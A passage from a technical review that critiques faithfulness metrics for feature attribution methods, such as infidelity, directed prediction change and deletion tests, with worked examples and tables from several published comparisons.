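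They conclude that a reliable score requires 640 perturbations, which took 82 minutes on average on one A100 GPU. Their own metric, directed prediction change, requires 40 runs of the network per image and took 10 minutes.

Both the noise and the cost look less serious when a tester compares many methods. If two attributions φ and ψ face the same draws, the gap between their squared errors on one draw is

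(I·φ − I·ψ) · (I·φ + I·ψ − 2·change)

When two methods are scored on the same draws, the square of the output change cancels in the gap between their scores. If neither method predicts much of the change, that square makes up most of both errors, so the gap is much less noisy than either score. Two methods can therefore still be distinguishable when their error ranges overlap. Sharing draws doesn't always reduce the noise, though. A and B make their mistakes on different removals, and the standard deviation of their gap per draw is 0.55 with shared draws and 0.47 with separate ones.

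The perturbed inputs in an infidelity test don't depend on the attribution, so a tester can run the network on them once, store the outputs and use them to score any number of attributions. Comparing 1,536 attributions of one image then takes 640 runs in total. Directed prediction change perturbs features in the order of their scores, so it can need 40 new runs for every attribution, or 61,440 for all 1,536. It is faster than the infidelity test for a few attributions, but loses that advantage when there are more than 16 to compare.

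Correlation tests have a similar sampling problem. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) computed faithfulness correlation on random subsets because the exact version, which covers every subset, takes too long. They removed half the pixels of handwritten digits but, to keep the running time reasonable, only 1,500 features of chest X-rays with over 50,000 pixels. The score depends on the subset size, so their results for the two datasets aren't comparable.

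### Directed prediction change

Iselborn and colleagues wanted a test for slopes that involves no random draws. Ordinary ranked deletion doesn't suit slopes because it favours contributions. They prove that any attribution that satisfies sensitivity-n for every n along the deletion path is optimal under ranked deletion, provided the ranking stays consistent along the way.

Their alternative has four steps:

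1. Replace features with a baseline value in the order of their scores, highest first, and record the change in output at each step.
2. Multiply each change by the sign of the feature's score and by the direction in which the feature moved.
3. Repeat with the lowest scores first.
4. Measure the area between the two curves, giving more weight to early steps. A larger area is better.

The second step is the new one. Take the linear model 3x₁ + x₂ at (−1, 2) with a baseline of 0:

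| Feature | Slope | Movement | Output change | Directed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Up by 1 | +3 | +3 |
| 2 | 1 | Down by 2 | −2 | +2 |

Ordinary deletion counts the rise of 3 against any attribution that ranks feature 1 first, although feature 1 has the larger slope. Multiplying by the two signs gives a positive number whenever the attribution predicted the right direction. (The paper's equations and its worked cases use opposite signs for the output change. The version here is the one that rewards correct slopes.)

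A test of whether directed prediction change favours slopes used integrated gradients without the final multiplication by the feature's change, which gives average slopes instead of contributions. Ordinary deletion scored these slopes lower than the contributions. Directed prediction change scored them higher on credit data, but the effect was weaker on images. Twenty steps cover a whole photograph, so each step replaces about 2,500 pixels, moving some up and others down. The metric sums the movements and the scores before taking their signs, so opposite directions can cancel.

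Ranked deletion has other faults even without random draws. The attribution still determines which inputs the network sees, those inputs are still off-distribution, and only the order of the attribution scores matters, not their sizes.

It can even reject the correct slopes of a linear model. At (−1, 5), the directed changes in the example become 3 and 5, because feature 2 is now further from its baseline. The true slopes rank feature 1 first, but ranking feature 2 first would produce the larger change earlier.

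### Where the two metrics disagree

Iselborn and colleagues compared their metric, directed prediction change, with infidelity over 4,744 settings of seven attribution methods, plus random scores and edge detectors as controls. LIME accounts for 4,530 of the settings, so they analysed it separately. Lower infidelity and higher directed prediction change both indicate a better attribution, so a negative Spearman correlation means that the two metrics agree.

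| Data and model | All but LIME | LIME alone | LIME settings | Unbeaten LIME settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 | 729 | 9 |
| Credit, neural network | −0.42 | 0.70 | 729 | 21 |
| Skin lesions, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 | 1,536 | 11 |
| Skin lesions, neural network | −0.42 | −0.64 | 1,536 | 13 |

The correlations without LIME show moderate agreement, but they are based on only about 50 settings per model. Those settings include the controls, which any reasonable metric should rank low, so the controls alone would produce some agreement.

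For LIME, the two metrics agree on two models, are almost unrelated on the third and contradict each other on the fourth. The paper also cites the last column as evidence of agreement. This column counts the settings that no other setting beats on both metrics. If the metrics agreed perfectly, only one setting would be unbeaten. But two unrelated rankings of 729 settings would leave about 7 unbeaten on average, and rankings of 1,536 would leave about 8. All four counts are higher than these averages, so they are not evidence of agreement.

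Iselborn and colleagues attribute the two exceptions to infidelity, partly because many LIME settings have nearly identical infidelities, so sampling noise could change their order. Noise might explain the correlation of −0.07, but it can't explain the one of 0.70, because random errors pull a correlation towards zero and don't reverse its sign.

Another reason concerns the colour that LIME uses to fill in missing parts of an image. On the linear skin-lesion model, infidelity gave better scores to settings that used the average colour of the whole dataset, while directed prediction change gave better scores to those that used the image's own average. The paper argues that the image's own average is a more local substitute, so infidelity must be wrong, but this assumes that the new metric is right. The correct slopes of a linear model are known, so comparing both groups of settings with them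 would have tested this directly.

LIME was also a poor choice for this comparison on images. It replaces whole segments of an image with a substitute colour, so its scores are contributions. The noise test treats them as slopes.

### The all-zero attribution

The remaining argument against infidelity concerns LIME settings that penalised large scores (regularisation) so heavily that every score came out close to zero. An all-zero attribution predicts no output change for any removal, so its infidelity is the mean squared output change, E[change²]. For the three-feature model with seven equally likely removals, that is 34/7, or 4.86.

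Some informative attributions have worse infidelity than the all-zero attribution. Doubling A to (2, 2, 4) keeps every sign and the order of the features, but its infidelity is 8.29. In general, an attribution beats the all-zero one only if its scores are less than twice as large as they would be at the scale that minimizes infidelity. A reaches this limit when its scores are multiplied by 1.73.

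This is reasonable for a forecast, because predicting no change is a natural minimum standard and a forecast with larger errors than that should score worse. It becomes a defect when people use the attribution only to rank features, because (2, 2, 4) puts them in the right order while (0, 0, 0) gives no ranking.

The rescaling that Yeh and colleagues used in their experiments changes the result:

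| Attribution | Plain infidelity | Rescaled | Rescaled, no negative multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 1, 2) | 0.286 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| A doubled: (2, 2, 4) | 8.29 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| A reversed: (−1, −1, −2) | 22 | 0.169 | 4.86 |
| All zeros: (0, 0, 0) | 4.86 | 4.86 | 4.86 |

Rescaling corrects the score of the doubled attribution, but it ranks the all-zero attribution last, behind even the reversed one. This is a defect because a reversed map is misleading, while a reader can see that an all-zero map is empty. Ruling out negative multipliers would fix the worst of this problem, because the reversed attribution would then tie with the all-zero one.

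Iselborn and colleagues object to this ordering, but they seem to have used a rescaled version of infidelity. Their random attributions have a standard deviation of 1. Without rescaling, noise of 0.2 on even a single feature would give forecasts with a mean square of 0.04, 50 times the highest infidelity in their comparison. Their objection therefore applies to rescaled infidelity, not to the original definition.

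They also say that their own metric, directed prediction change, puts near-zero settings at the bottom of the ranking. In their results, infidelity did this, while directed prediction change gave these settings scores near zero and ranked some other settings lower. On the credit network, most of the range of LIME scores under directed prediction change lies below zero, so near-zero settings rank near the top on that metric and last on infidelity. This may account for part of the correlation of 0.70.

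An all-zero attribution scores E[change²]. If the near-zero settings scored close to this, as they should, then the best LIME setting on either skin-lesion model predicted at most about 1% of the squared output change. The correlations of −0.07 and −0.64 would then come from ranking attributions that all predict almost none of the output change under noise.

Without rescaling, even a perfect attribution can have higher infidelity than the all-zero one if its units differ from those of the output being measured. For example, when the noise is small, the gradient of a two-class model's logit overestimates changes in probability at least fourfold, so its infidelity is at least nine times that of the all-zero attribution.

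### Stability across images and small changes

Several studies have tested the metrics themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed methods that psychologists use to check whether different raters give consistent marks. They trained one network on small photographs, then scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images. As metrics, they used ranked deletion in both orders and the faithfulness estimate, which they computed by removing 100 random pixels one at a time.

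They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if a metric ranks the methods identically on every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. The faithfulness estimate scored between 0.04 and 0.18, depending on the replacement colour and on whether the ranking included the edge detector. The highest score for deletion was 0.48. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

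Low agreement across images doesn't necessarily mean the metric is unreliable, because one attribution method may be better on frogs and another on ships. The network was also more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, and changing a single pixel of those images can hardly change the probability. Repeating the test on the same image would be a cleaner check. Tomsett and colleagues set this check aside because their attribution methods and network give the same output every time, but a metric with random perturbations can still give a different score on each run. They didn't test infidelity, and they present their results as an illustration rather than a general finding.

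In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) tested how reliable such metrics are. They made changes to the input or the network's weights that were too small to affect the prediction, and checked whether each metric still gave similar scores and ranked the attribution methods in the same order. They also made changes large enough to alter the prediction, and checked whether the scores differed and got worse. A metric's overall mark is the average of these four checks, and 1 is perfect. On ImageNet, faithfulness correlation scored 0.480 and pixel-flipping, a ranked-deletion test, scored 0.698.

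Faithfulness correlation does worst on the check on order. After a tiny change, only 34% of the methods kept their rank in one version of the experiment and 33% in the other, compared with 71% and 72% for pixel-flipping. Randomly shuffling the three methods in the experiment would leave a third of them in place on average, so on single ImageNet photographs the ranking from faithfulness correlation was no more stable than a random one.

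The checks that make large changes to the network are a less fair test of a faithfulness metric. They recompute the explanation for the changed network and test it on that same network. The gradient of a linear model predicts its output perfectly whatever the weights are, so scrambling the weights need not lower a correct metric's score. Faithfulness correlation fell about half the time after such changes, and its failure to fall the rest of the time may not be a fault.

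A metric can also be stable but irrelevant to faithfulness. In the same experiment, a measure of the spread of attribution scores ranked the methods in the same order after small changes. It can't measure faithfulness because it never runs the network.

Averaging over many images reduces the noise. Kavak and Wachinger used between 1,000 and 1,480 images per dataset to compare integrated gradients averaged over 16 random baselines with an alternative that averages 16 paths from one baseline. The first method had significantly better faithfulness correlation in all six combinations of dataset and network. But the metric missed a smaller difference. Swapping the baselines of a generative method between images improved deletion scores in all 12 comparisons, while faithfulness correlation showed no difference in 10 and was better with the original baselines in the other two.

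Removing larger pieces of an image may also help. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* proposed a version of sensitivity-n that removes random segments instead of random pixels, and found that this version separated signal from noise better on high-dimensional data.

### Agreement between metrics

Metrics that are supposed to measure the same thing often give different results. Tomsett and colleagues found that the correlation across images between the faithfulness estimate and most-relevant-first deletion ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the size of the gradient. Scores for most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first deletion should correlate negatively, because a good attribution should score high on the first and low on the second. The correlation was positive for every method and reached 0.77 for SHAP. A likely reason is that some images lose their class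 score easily whichever pixels are deleted first, so the scores depend partly on the image.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* extended this work to eight datasets and 13 metrics, including infidelity and sensitivity-n. It also found that the metrics seem to measure different concepts, and that results from one dataset don't necessarily carry over to another.

The largest of these comparisons is by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They applied 20 metrics to 17 methods on photographs, medical scans and 3D shapes, 7,560 combinations in total. For each method, they tested whether its ranks varied less across metrics than random ranks would. On images, the metrics agreed in most cases for KernelSHAP and two related methods. They agreed in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM,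 which weights a network's internal feature maps.

That figure is an average over tests of faithfulness, stability and simplicity, so it doesn't describe faithfulness tests alone. The statistical test can also miss real agreement because each group has at most 11 metrics.

The three simplicity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues think all three were wrong. The metrics gave higher complexity scores to compact, localised maps than to scattered ones, probably because they treat each pixel separately. Metrics can therefore agree because they share a mistake.

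To deal with conflicting metrics, Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods on many metrics and reporting each method's average rank and its spread. This protects against picking a metric that happens to favour one method. But the average depends on how many metrics of each kind the tester includes. For example, adding three more deletion tests would shift it towards methods that do well on deletion.

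Scores still conflict in newer benchmarks. In Kavak and Wachinger's results, gradient times input ranks first of 13 methods on monotonicity correlation, fifth on faithfulness correlation and ninth on the faithfulness estimate. The gradient and its absolute value also get identical scores on monotonicity correlation and on the faithfulness estimate, on every dataset and network. Monotonicity correlation ignores signs by definition, but the faithfulness estimate should depend on them, so the benchmark's version apparently ignores them too.

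The same benchmark omits infidelity and max-sensitivity without explanation. Plain infidelity would have been a poor fit because some of the benchmark's 15 methods produce slopes and others produce contributions.

Stability and faithfulness scores can also disagree. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable of the methods they tested but had the lowest faithfulness correlation. Yeh and colleagues had found that smoothing usually lowers infidelity. These results are compatible because SmoothGrad estimates slopes, while faithfulness correlation tests contributions.

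### Different questions or wrong answers

Shanklin and colleagues quote an earlier judgment that some faithfulness metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They reply that metrics can disagree without being faulty, because each one tests a different claim about the model. They prove that metrics can produce opposite rankings even without measurement error. They treat errors in measuring a single agreed quantity as a separate problem, which validation can settle.

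This reply explains much of the disagreement. Deletion and faithfulness correlation use the scores differently, and replacing pixels with random colours tests a different change from replacing them with the average. The reply also explains why the correct gradient of a linear model scores poorly on ordinary deletion, since deletion tests contributions and the gradient gives slopes.

Differences in what metrics measure can explain why they disagree with each other, but not why a single metric gives inconsistent results. If faithfulness correlation ranks three methods differently after a change that leaves the prediction intact, it is still measuring the same thing, so at least one of the rankings is unreliable. These differences also don't account for unit errors, such as testing logit gradients on probabilities without rescaling.

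The best way to find errors of this kind would be to compare the scores against known true attributions, but these are hard to get. Tomsett and colleagues tried to get them by building images from simple rules. This worked only with very simple models, and the results didn't match what they saw with more complex ones. Hedström and colleagues point out that even when we know which features determine the label, the network may rely on others.

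Even if we know the model's formula, we can't always identify a single correct attribution. When features interact, several attributions can be defensible, and none may get a perfect score. The clear failures are cases where a metric scores a wrong attribution better than a right one on an additive model, using perturbations and units that suit both attributions.

Attributions that are known to be wrong are easier to find. An edge detector doesn't use the network, so a faithfulness metric should rank it last. In the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, the faithfulness estimate ranked it last with both replacement colours, even though the estimate's scores for all the methods were close to zero. Least-relevant-first deletion ranked the edge detector among the best. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas removes little that the network needs.
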